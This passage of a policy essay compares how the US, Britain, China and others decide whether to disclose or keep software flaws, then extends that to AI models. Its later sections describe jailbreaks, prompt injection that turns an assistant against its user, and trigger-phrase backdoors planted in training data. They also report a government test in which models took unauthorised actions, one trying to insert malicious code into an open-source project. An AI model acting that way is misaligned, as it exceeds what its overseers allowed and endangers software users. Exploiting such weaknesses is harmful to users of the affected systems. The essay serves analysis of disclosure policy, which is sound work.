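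To include leaks in the earlier calculation, suppose a flaw has a 5.7 percent chance of rediscovery each year and a separate 3 percent chance of leaking. The chance that it stays secret for a year is 0.943 × 0.97, or about 91.5 percent, so the chance that it is rediscovered or leaked is about 8.5 percent. Over five years that chance rises to 36 percent, compared with 25 percent from rediscovery alone. In the router example, where break-ins would cost $500 million and the intelligence was worth $40 million, the expected harm rises from $28.5 million to about $43 million. That is more than the intelligence is worth, so the NSA should tell the maker, even though the rediscovery rate hasn't changed. A public leak would probably cause more than $500 million in harm, because many attackers would get the exploit on the same day.

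Nobody outside the government knows whether 3 percent is too high or too low, because the number of flaws that agencies held is secret. The known cases suggest that an agency's own count of its leaks would be too low. Symantec published its findings on Buckeye three years after the group's first known attack with the tool, and Itkin and Cohen published theirs about seven years after APT31 made its copy. If the Shadow Brokers had sold their collection quietly instead of publishing it, the public might still not know about the theft.

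The 2017 charter asks officials how likely attackers are to learn of a flaw, which can cover theft as well as rediscovery. But the board relies largely on the agency that holds the flaw to estimate the risk of theft, and that agency would have to admit its own weaknesses to give a high estimate. The Snowden leak in 2013 had made an estimate close to zero hard for the NSA to defend even before the Shadow Brokers appeared.

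## How Britain, China and other states handle the same choice

Britain keeps some software flaws secret, even though WannaCry reached British hospitals with the help of an exploit that an American agency had written. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, chooses which flaws to withhold through its Equities Process. When it first described the process publicly, on 29 November 2018, it acknowledged that it does not disclose every vulnerability it finds (GCHQ, 2018). In China, the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, runs a national database meant to warn people about flaws. Since 2021, companies in China have also had to report new flaws to the government within 48 hours.

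### Britain's Equities Process

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British companies and public services protect their networks, is part of GCHQ. The NCSC's chief executive makes the final decision on whether to disclose or retain a flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. In the US process, the NSA's defensive and intelligence staff share the Defense Department's seat on the board.

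Suppose a GCHQ analyst finds the flaw in the office router. A technical panel with experts from GCHQ, the NCSC, the other intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence examines it first, then the case goes to the Equity Board. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspects how British agencies use their surveillance powers. According to its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, the board's chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, who answers to the NCSC's chief executive. Other departments take part "as required", so the board might invite health officials to discuss a router that hospitals use, but nothing published guarantees them a seat.

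The board can pass a case up to the Equities Oversight Committee, which the NCSC's chief executive chairs. In exceptional cases, the chief executive can refer it to the director of GCHQ and, if necessary, to the Foreign Secretary, the minister responsible for GCHQ.

The process starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. GCHQ can keep a flaw secret only if doing so has a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. Officials consider whether they can reduce the risk another way, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, and how much danger keeping it secret would create for Britain and its allies. They review each decision within 12 months.

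ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* describes the test as a balance of potential damage. Under that test, GCHQ could keep a flaw secret if it was worth £41 million to the agency and the expected harm was £40 million. A "clear and overriding" benefit, by contrast, should require a much wider margin, but GCHQ has not said how wide. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said a flaw might also be kept secret because disclosure could make a product's users less safe. This might be true of the router if few owners would install the patch.

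Neither GCHQ nor the NSA submits flaws shared by the other to its own country's review. GCHQ is supposed to consider the risk to allies before it keeps a flaw of its own, but British officials are unlikely to know much about the equipment in American hospitals.

### Whether the NCSC is independent enough

The NCSC's chief executive is also a director at GCHQ, so the person who decides works for the agency that wants to use the flaw. A parliamentary committee heard of "unresolved tensions" arising from the NCSC's place inside GCHQ. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the publication of the process but complained that the decision-makers came almost exclusively from the intelligence community. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the group asks for representatives of industry and non-governmental organisations to take part.

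Levy replied that the other agencies would still look for flaws if the NCSC were separate, but the NCSC "would be much less likely to see those vulnerabilities and have a voice" in what happened to them. He seems right that it would see fewer flaws. The FBI kept its iPhone method from the American board, and an agency with no colleagues in GCHQ might have trouble even learning that a flaw existed. His point about having a voice is weaker, because the government could give a separate NCSC a vote by law. The US Department of Commerce has a voice in these decisions without belonging to the NSA.

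In November 2018, GCHQ invited the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) to provide external oversight of its equities process, and the Home Office's *The Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022* made this oversight a legal duty. The Commissioner must now keep the process under review through audits, inspections and investigations, but the regulations include no power to overturn a decision.

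Inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and watched the Equity Board at work. This was more scrutiny than SecurityWeek had expected, given that the law forbids the Commissioner to jeopardise an intelligence operation. IPCO reported that GCHQ made careful decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far it was assessing their combined risk over time. The combined risk matters because an agency with 20 flaws can expect to lose one fairly often, even if each looks safe.

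By January 2022 the inspectors were satisfied that the process was working effectively and that GCHQ recorded its reasons in enough detail. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2022*, they still wanted to know how GCHQ made sure it considered flaws that other public authorities had found or bought. If a British police force bought a tool for unlocking phones, as the FBI did, GCHQ might not hear about the flaw it exploits.

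The Commissioner can demand documents and has had to use that power. In July 2024 the then Foreign Secretary refused to hand over papers about authorisations for overseas activity, and his successor released them that September after a formal request. Funding may be a bigger problem than access to documents. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the Equities Process among the duties the Commissioner has taken on since 2017 without extra funding. The budget for 2025/26 is £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before, and the Commissioner warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

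The public learns less about outcomes in Britain than in the United States. GCHQ reports on the process each year to the Foreign Secretary, but it has no duty to tell the public how many flaws it keeps or discloses. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has published a fragment of one case, which The Record's *GCHQ shrinks amid recruitment and retention challenges* quotes. In late 2022 GCHQ told the committee that under its equities process it had "no option" but to act on an unacceptable cyber-security risk. The published text redacts what the action was. The committee was worried about GCHQ's recruitment and vetting. One guess is that an insider compromised a secret flaw and GCHQ then had to disclose it, but the redactions allow other explanations.

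### Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and Germany

Canada divides the decision more evenly. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) has both missions, and two directors general, one from the defensive side and one from the intelligence side, jointly chair its board. The board also includes the police and the domestic intelligence service, and must reach consensus. If it can't, the case goes to the heads of the two sides and then to the chief of CSE. Canada's review agency, NSIRA, began examining the arrangement in September 2023 and published its opening letters in July 2025 as *Communications Security Establishment's Equities Management Framework* (2025), but no findings seem to be public yet. The Australian Signals Directorate also has both missions and makes the decision itself, and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security checks its work. The Dutch intelligence services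 decide for themselves too, under an independent review committee, but Dutch police need a judge's permission to delay telling a maker about an unknown flaw. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2021 that the state must regulate how its authorities weigh these interests, though the government doesn't seem to have published a process like GCHQ's.

### China's vulnerability database

The China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD) publishes descriptions of flaws and links to patches, mainly for Chinese companies and citizens. *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, a November 2017 study by the American security company Recorded Future, traces the database to an office of the Ministry of State Security, which spies both abroad and at home. The database and the office had the same address, floor and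 telephone numbers. Recorded Future compared the arrangement to the CIA running the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

A late entry in CNNVD delays the warning to a Chinese company that relies on the database, which gives an attacker more time to get into the company's computers. It can't keep a flaw secret from the world, as the NSA's silence did with EternalBlue, because the flaws in the study were already public.

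Recorded Future compared the publication dates of 17,940 flaws that became public between September 2015 and September 2017 and appeared in both CNNVD and the NVD. CNNVD was usually faster, taking 13 days on average against 33 for the NVD. The researchers then looked for outliers, which they defined as flaws that the NVD published within six days but CNNVD took more than 28 days to publish. They chose 28 days to rule out ordinary causes of delay, such as holidays and computer problems. They found 268 outliers, or 1.5 percent of the total. CNNVD published most of them within 50 days, but 15 percent of them took more than 120.

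About 43 percent of the outliers had a "high" rating on the standard severity scale, compared with about a third of all flaws. Over the whole sample, CNNVD took three days longer on average to publish a high-severity flaw than a less severe one, while the NVD published the most severe flaws fastest. Priscilla Moriuchi, one of the researchers, told The Register (2018) that China was also comparatively slow to publish flaws with known exploits, though the study based this finding on only 44 flaws.

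Recorded Future also found three groups of outliers in which a company or project had announced several flaws on the same day:

| Flaws announced together | Less severe flaws appeared after | More severe flaws appeared after |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, April 2017 | 36 days | 57 days |
| Cisco, April 2017 | 42 days | 148 days |
| Linux (Android), April 2017 | 44 days at the earliest | 156 days at the latest |

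Two cases looked especially suspicious. CNNVD published a Microsoft Office flaw 57 days after its disclosure, and in the meantime a suspected Chinese group was using the flaw to hack analysts at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. The second case was a backdoor in phone software from Adups, a Shanghai company, that sent users' text messages and call records to a server in China. CNNVD published it 236 days after the NVD did, the longest delay in the study, and left out most of what the backdoor did.

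Finally, Recorded Future examined 32 flaws that malware linked to Chinese hacking groups had exploited. CNNVD normally published first 43 percent of the time, but it did so for only one of these flaws. The company concluded that the ministry was probably holding back severe flaws while it assessed them for its own operations or went on using them.

### Other explanations for the delays

The way Recorded Future chose the outliers could by itself explain why so many were severe. A flaw counted as an outlier only if it appeared quickly in the NVD, and the NVD publishes severe flaws faster. Suppose that 300 of 900 flaws are severe, and that the NVD quickly publishes 60 percent of the severe ones and 40 percent of the others. The quickly published group then contains 180 severe flaws and 240 others, so 43 percent of it is severe, compared with 33 percent of all flaws. If CNNVD delayed flaws from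 this group at random, about 43 percent of the delayed ones would still be severe. Recorded Future should have compared the outliers with the flaws that the NVD published quickly, not with all published flaws.

The result for the 32 exploited flaws is also weaker than it looks. CNNVD published 30 of them within six days, faster than its own average, and came second because the NVD published 31 within a day. Recorded Future ran the same test on 13 flaws that NSA-linked tools had exploited, and the NVD was first for 11. Chinese officials had no obvious reason to protect American operations, so the NVD's speed with dangerous flaws probably explains much of the pattern. The sample is small, though, and the ministry may have wanted to use those flaws itself, as the Chinese group Buckeye did with one of the NSA's.

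Routine processing could explain some of the other delays. CNNVD published the Microsoft Office flaw after the same delay as three other Microsoft flaws from that month's announcement, which suggests that someone processed them as a batch. The timing doesn't show whether the ministry held back the whole batch to protect one operation. Officials may have delayed publishing the Adups backdoor to spare a Chinese company embarrassment, though that would still be a bad reason to leave phone users uninformed.

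The differences within the three groups are harder to dismiss. The flaws in each group became public on the same day, so the NVD's practices can't account for the gap, and the slower entries that Recorded Future examined contained no extra analysis to explain the delay. Staff may have handled severe flaws under a slower procedure. But an intelligence agency has a good reason to delay the most urgent warnings, while a warning service has none.

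### The altered publication dates

Recorded Future checked the database again a few months later. *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports that CNNVD had backdated 267 of the 268 outliers, by 57 days on average, so that it appeared to have published them at about the same time as the NVD. CNNVD changed the Office flaw's date from 7 June 2017 to 13 April, and the Adups backdoor's from 6 September to 13 January.

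The changes targeted entries that CNNVD had published late. Recorded Future checked some of the flaws that had not been late and found their dates unchanged. It also identified 75 new outliers from the two months before its first study came out, and CNNVD had backdated 72 of them. Recorded Future had not published the full list of outliers, so somebody at CNNVD must have worked out which entries were late and changed their dates.

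The change could hurt people who relied on the database. If hackers had used the Office flaw against a Chinese company on 15 May 2017, the company would have had no warning from CNNVD, but an investigator who later read the altered entry would conclude that it had ignored one for a month. Chinese law can hold companies responsible for security failures, so the company might be penalised for missing a warning that didn't exist at the time.

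The backdating is strong evidence that somebody wanted to conceal the delays, but weaker evidence of why they happened. Recorded Future went too far in seeing "no other logical explanation" for the changes than an attempt to hide the ministry's evaluation of flaws, because an official who was merely embarrassed by slow work might have done the same. Still, the backdating makes innocent explanations for the delays less likely, since the database's operators could have disclosed a harmless backlog.

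Outsiders could catch CNNVD only because it publishes dated entries that anyone can compare with the NVD's. GCHQ publishes no list of the flaws it has considered, so nobody outside government could test British decisions in the same way. This difference partly explains why there is more public evidence against China than against Britain.

### China's 48-hour rule

In 2017 China's Ministry of Public Security barred the country's security experts from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where they had been winning large prizes for showing flaws in widely used products. The head of Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, said that year that flaws were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". But *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council report by Cary and Del Rosso (2023), explains that the government still received only the flaws that people chose to report.

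Under rules that took effect in September 2021, a company that does business in China must report a flaw in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. The duty also seems to cover flaws that a company finds in other people's software. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry, and they may not release code that shows how to exploit it. In December 2021 regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported to them a flaw in Log4j, which is widely used free software.

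Waiting for a patch before publishing is normal in coordinated disclosure, but China is unusual in requiring manufacturers to tell the government so early. If the router's maker sells in China and needs 90 days to write a patch, the ministry will know about the flaw for about 88 days before customers can fix it.

The rules require the industry ministry, which is not an intelligence agency, to share the reports it receives with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs a second vulnerability database, and its partner organisations can see the reports. One partner is the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau, the bureau that runs CNNVD. Another is Beijing Topsec, an army contractor that investigators have linked to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem. Some partners presumably use the reports to protect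 their customers, as they are supposed to.

The Ministry of State Security also has its own suppliers. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 security companies that provide flaws to CNNVD. Together, these companies have at least 1,190 researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* lists rewards including money, honorary titles and better access to government contracts. Recorded Future (2025) reports that this network is still growing.

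Several organisations have concluded that Chinese hackers use the flaws the government collects. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states this as fact. Microsoft, more cautiously, reported in 2022 that China-based hacking groups were using more zero-days and called the new rules a "likely" cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this finding as a sign that earlier fears had come true.

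The evidence is thinner than these statements suggest. Microsoft had less than a year of data, which Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge is too little to show a trend. Chinese groups might have used more zero-days anyway, because they had been investing in finding them for years, and defenders may have become better at noticing their use. None of these findings traces a particular flaw from a company's report to a break-in. It is unclear how soon the industry ministry passes reports on. If it waits until a patch is out, the reports are much less useful to hackers, though still useful against owners who are slow to install it.

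The rules have not clearly made the public better informed either. CNCERT/CC's database published fewer flaws after the rules took effect, and in 2022 it stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems, probably because it was waiting for patches. Chinese intelligence officers therefore have a way to learn about more flaws before anyone can fix them, and Chinese power plants get fewer warnings from the database. The officers very likely take advantage of this at least sometimes, but how often is not publicly known.

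## What a security agency could gain by withholding knowledge about AI models

Chinese officials who receive reports under the 48-hour rule learn about vulnerabilities in other people's systems before the owners can fix them. An AI incident body would also receive reports of such vulnerabilities, as well as reports of models that misbehave when given a certain phrase and models that can write working exploits. A security agency that hosted the body would have a strong reason to withhold some of these reports but hardly any reason to withhold others.

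### Five kinds of knowledge

| What the body learns | Who could exploit it | Who could fix it | What secrecy would preserve | Does the VEP charter cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the software that runs a model | Anyone who can reach the software | The software's maker | Access to users' data or the developer's computers | Yes |
| A weakness in a model's safeguards | Anyone who can get text to the model | The developer, often only in part | Forbidden help from the model, or control of someone else's assistant | Unclear |
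| Hidden behaviour or poisoned training data | Whoever planted it or learns what sets it off | The developer, once it knows what to look for | Control over a model that an adversary uses | Probably, if it is a weakness someone planted |
| A dangerous capability | Anyone with access to the model | Nobody, though the developer can limit access | A head start over rivals | No |
| A flaw that a model has found in other software | Anyone who finds it | That software's maker | Access to every system that runs it | Yes |

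A model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Ordinary programs load it, pass it users' requests and connect it to websites. A programming mistake in one of those programs is a vulnerability like any other, so the charter covers it. The charter also covers a flaw that a model finds in somebody else's product, such as the router flaw, just as if an NSA analyst had found it unaided.

However, an AI company may find the router flaw first. If it tells the router's maker, the government can no longer withhold the flaw. If it instead tells the government and waits for advice, officials can influence how long hospitals stay exposed.

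Safeguards include the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and the filters that check its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak gets past these safeguards so that the model helps its user with something forbidden, such as writing malware. An agency has little use for a jailbreak if it can get an unrestricted version of the model from the developer. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, and can turn the model against that user. An agency might use one to make a foreign ministry's AI assistant send out the ministry's files. The agency could try to keep either weakness out of the VEP by calling it misuse of an available feature.

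Someone who slips text into a model's training data may be able to plant hidden behaviour that appears only when the model is given a chosen phrase. The developer doesn't know the phrase, so its tests may miss the behaviour. An agency that discovered the phrase could use it against anyone who relied on the model, or leave the behaviour in place for a while to see who else used the phrase.

Planted behaviour seems to fit the definition of a vulnerability in federal law. According to the text on congress.wiki, it covers a weakness that "could be exploited or could affect" a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Because the definition includes "or could affect", harmful behaviour that nobody planted or can control, such as deleting files without permission, might also count.

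The Vulnerabilities Equities Process usually doesn't cover a dangerous AI capability, and keeping the capability secret preserves an agency's head start only until another model can do the same thing. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, had found the two models comparable. Anthropic was limiting Mythos to a small group at the time, but anyone could use GPT-5.5, so secrecy about what Mythos could do would have hidden very little by then.

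### Why the pressure to withhold could carry over

Suppose the NSA learns of a weakness that makes a popular AI assistant leak what it reads, and that a foreign ministry and a hospital both use the assistant. If the ministry is secretly buying missiles, that news is equally useful to the agency whether it comes through the assistant or a router. The assistant may be the better target, because its user might have connected it to email, files and calendars.

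The NSA is also interested in models that rivals build. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that Chinese companies were "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. A model trained this way might inherit some of the original's weaknesses. If it did, an agency that reported a weakness to the American developer might also lose a way into the Chinese model, since the next Chinese version might learn from the corrected American model.

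A capable model is also an offensive tool. An agency that uses one to find zero-days has reason to hide how good the model is, because a target that knew might replace its old equipment. The developer will usually know roughly what its model can do, but the agency might learn more by testing it on secret problems. For example, classified tests might show that a model can break into the control system of a particular foreign power station. If the agency told the developer, the developer could add a filter that blocks such requests, which would protect American power stations with similar equipment. But telling the developer would reveal what the agency was interested in, and the filter might hinder the agency's own use of the model.

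### Why a hosted model is different

A developer can fix a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the developer's own computers, for every user at once. This is an important consideration, but it favours disclosure less clearly than it seems to.

Suppose as many offices use the assistant as used the router. In the router example, disclosure protected 40 percent of the offices within a year. A fix to the hosted assistant would protect all of them on the first day, so disclosure would protect two and a half times as many offices.

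The agency also loses more. If its target is no quicker than other owners to patch its router, the agency has a 60 percent chance of still having access after a year. With the hosted assistant, it has no chance. Its expected loss therefore rises from 40 percent of the intelligence's value to all of it, which is also two and a half times as much. On these assumptions, the quick fix increases the gains and losses from disclosure by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is larger. But an agency that counts mainly its own losses would resist disclosure more strongly than it would for the router.

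Other features of hosted models favour disclosure. Attackers who have never been able to download a model can't study its fix the way they can study a router's patch. A disclosure is also less likely to leak before the fix is ready, because only one company has to know about the problem, rather than a company and 300,000 technicians.

The developer can also keep records of what people send to a hosted model, whereas a router's maker normally cannot see the messages that reach its customers' routers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes months of testing in which AISI looked for jailbreaks that worked on almost any forbidden request. Towards the end, AISI's attempts set off so many automatic warnings that OpenAI thought it would probably have caught and banned a real attacker. An agency that secretly exploited a hosted model would run a similar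 risk.

An agency that uses the same model has a further reason to want it fixed, since its own documents are at risk. This reason is strong if the agency's analysts use the public service, but weaker if they use a separate copy on a classified network that the agency can protect without telling anyone, much as the NSA tries to shield government systems when it withholds an ordinary flaw.

The incentive to withhold knowledge therefore seems real, but its strength depends on the weakness. An agency has little to gain from keeping jailbreaks secret, but a good deal from keeping secret a weakness it can use to obtain other people's documents.

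### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run the model. They can't recall or repair the copies of these open-weight models. They can publish a corrected version, but each user has to install it, as with the router. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models.

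Open weights make it more attractive for an agency to keep a model's weaknesses secret. The agency can search for them in a downloaded copy on its own machines, where the developer can't see what it is trying. If the developer later fixes a weakness, a ministry that keeps using the old version remains vulnerable. Jailbreaks are an exception, because someone who has the weights can often retrain the model to stop refusing and doesn't need a secret jailbreak.

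The developer's nationality also matters. Suppose an American hospital and a Chinese ministry run the same Chinese open-weight model, and the NSA discovers a hidden phrase that makes it leak documents. If the NSA told the developer, the 48-hour rule might oblige the company to tell the Chinese government, which could use the phrase against the hospital before a corrected version was ready. The NSA would therefore have a defensive reason not to tell the developer first. It could instead warn the hospital to stop using the model. But a warning to every hospital would soon reach the ministry too, so if the NSA were using the phrase to read the ministry's files, it would also have an intelligence reason to say nothing.

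Delay does the most damage just before a release. Suppose an incident body learns that a model can break into hospital equipment, and that the developer will publish the weights in two weeks. The developer can postpone the release if the body tells it at once. But if the body's host takes three weeks to decide whether to share the finding, thousands of people may already have copies that can't be recalled. The VEP would be too slow even if everyone acted in good faith, because its board normally meets once a month.

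### What government testers told developers in 2025

Two government testing bodies have passed their findings to developers. They are AISI, part of Britain's science ministry, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), President Trump gave CAISI the task of working with developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks.

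In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. CAISI found two flaws in the product's software and at first thought that other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's account attributes it to CAISI.) CAISI then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the model itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

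The case combined two software flaws, which the VEP charter plainly covers, with a weakness in a model, which the charter may not cover. Under the charter, officials consider, among other things, whether a flaw can cause harm by itself. An agency that submitted only the software flaws could have truthfully said that they looked harmless, while withholding the model weakness that made them dangerous.

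AISI spent that summer testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. The reports led OpenAI to change its products, change how it enforced its policies, and retrain its filters. For example, AISI found settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters, and OpenAI corrected them. AISI judged that the whole system had become substantially stronger.

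Both bodies also tested the filters that Anthropic uses to block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes weaknesses they found before and after the company released its models. Anthropic patched some of them. One jailbreak was serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness. Another was recent, and Anthropic was still using it to improve its defences.

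These cases show that government bodies can find serious weaknesses and report them quickly. They are weaker evidence of what a security agency would do, because neither CAISI nor AISI has the job of breaking into foreign systems. The accounts also come from companies describing what testers told them, so they would not include any weakness a tester withheld.

The testers also had a practical reason to report weaknesses. Both companies took part voluntarily and gave the testers unreleased safeguards, internal documents and versions of their models with protections removed. A company that caught a tester hiding a weakness would probably end that access. An incident body that depended on voluntary reports would have a similar reason not to hide what it learned, provided that developers could find out what it was hiding. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers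 to improve model security* gives the work two purposes, helping developers and improving governments' understanding of AI's risks. What the institute learns may therefore reach other parts of the British government, including some with different interests.

The closest case to a security agency helping an AI developer is that of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons. It worked with Anthropic on safeguards against the misuse of models for nuclear purposes, so an agency can evidently hold deep secrets and still help a developer. But the NNSA's interests aligned with Anthropic's, because it had no obvious use for a model that explained nuclear weapons to the public. The NSA's interests would differ from a developer's if a weakness in a model gave the agency access to a foreign ministry's files.

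### The reports of 2026

In a similar case in 2026, AISI took only six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked, according to The Decoder. A developer can update a hosted model centrally, but it can't always be certain that the update fixes the problem. OpenAI was able to repair the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in a day, but a filter that blocks one jailbreak may miss the next.

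The six hours are also evidence against any claim that only the NSA could find such a weakness. An agency that can find another jailbreak in an afternoon loses very little by reporting this one, although reporting it may protect hardly anybody if others are so easy to find. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that AISI went on to find more jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI says it dealt with the ones AISI reported.

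That summer, AISI reported how models had behaved rather than a weakness in them. On 25 July it began a routine test of hacking ability on imitation networks. On 3 August it told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond what the test allowed. The findings were public by 7 August. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious one, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Two of the 19 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

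The test deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against misuse, so 19 actions in 122 runs is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see this behaviour. The timing of the disclosure is more useful evidence. OpenAI heard within nine days of the start of the test, and the public within two weeks. AISI had no obvious interest in keeping the behaviour secret. A security agency that wanted to use the same models for its own operations might have been slower to disclose that they sometimes exceed their instructions.

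### Telling the developer without telling the public

An agency can tell a developer about a weakness and keep it from everyone else, and with AI there are good reasons to do so for longer than usual. Somebody who reads about a router flaw still has to write an exploit, but anyone who reads a full description of a jailbreak can type it in and use it. Some weaknesses also have no complete fix, and a report may contain patients' records or a company's trade secrets.

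Those are reasons not to tell the public. Hardly any of them apply to the developer, which needs the details to repair the model. The exceptions are unusual, such as when the developer's own staff may have planted the weakness or when the developer has to pass reports to a hostile government.

Government bodies can often publish the important part of what they know about AI models without revealing how to carry out an attack. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. A hospital can use such figures to decide how quickly it needs to install patches, and publishing them doesn't give criminals a way to break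 in.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has gone a little further. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes the office's finding that investigators could bypass the safeguards on four major AI platforms. The investigators obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and for building an explosive. The office has no spying mission that publishing such a finding could harm.

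### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

In the hardest recent case, models found flaws in other people's systems. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). They have not published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries.

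The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no single company can patch them. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which does not share these weaknesses and was designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027.

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up the change and to remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites and cryptocurrencies use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA did not say whether anyone had broken those methods.

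The companies already knew about the weaknesses, so the government was withholding details only from the public. That was defensible, because naming the weak method would tell every attacker with a capable model where to look, and owners can follow the advice to change without knowing why. Two days earlier, Anthropic had been more open about a different discovery. It published an attack on one family of post-quantum methods after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government, but that attack was only theoretical, so publishing it carried little risk.

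However, the vagueness caused problems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. A hospital that can afford only one large computer project this year can't easily tell whether to adopt new encryption or replace its old routers first.

The NSA's two missions also conflict here. The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and it could presumably do the same. US government agencies have until 2035 to finish changing their encryption, and many foreign ministries may take as long. If the NSA knows which methods are weak and its targets do not, it may gain intelligence for years. But no public evidence shows that it has used the weaknesses, and its call for everyone to hurry should eventually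 end its own access too.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and argues that the VEP is biased in how it weighs secrecy against safety. It isn't publicly known whether the Equities Review Board considered them. The charter would exclude them if the maker of the flawed method already knew about them, but it is unclear who counts as the maker of a mathematical method. Perhaps the closest is NIST, which sets the civilian standards.

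Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA had halted AI research on cryptography at the companies and proposed rules for future work. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow that research. Anthropic and OpenAI defend such research, arguing that people come to trust encryption when it survives repeated attempts to break it. Large technology companies and independent experts said that controls would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

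If the report is right, the NSA may have had a purely defensive motive, because a spy could steal any new attack that a company discovers, as thieves stole EternalBlue from the NSA. But a halt would also protect any weakness that the NSA already knew about and was using, because fewer people would be looking for it. The charter governs what agencies do with flaws they have learned of, and it contains no rule about asking other people to stop looking for flaws.

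## The NSA's role in US assessment of AI models since 2026

In June 2026 President Trump gave the Director of the NSA the power to decide which AI models are good enough at hacking for the government to examine before their release. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had given NIST, which has no spying mission, early access to the companies' models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The change came after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its skill at hacking in April, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

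### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA shared the work, but the NSA's Director makes the determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, none of whom has a veto.

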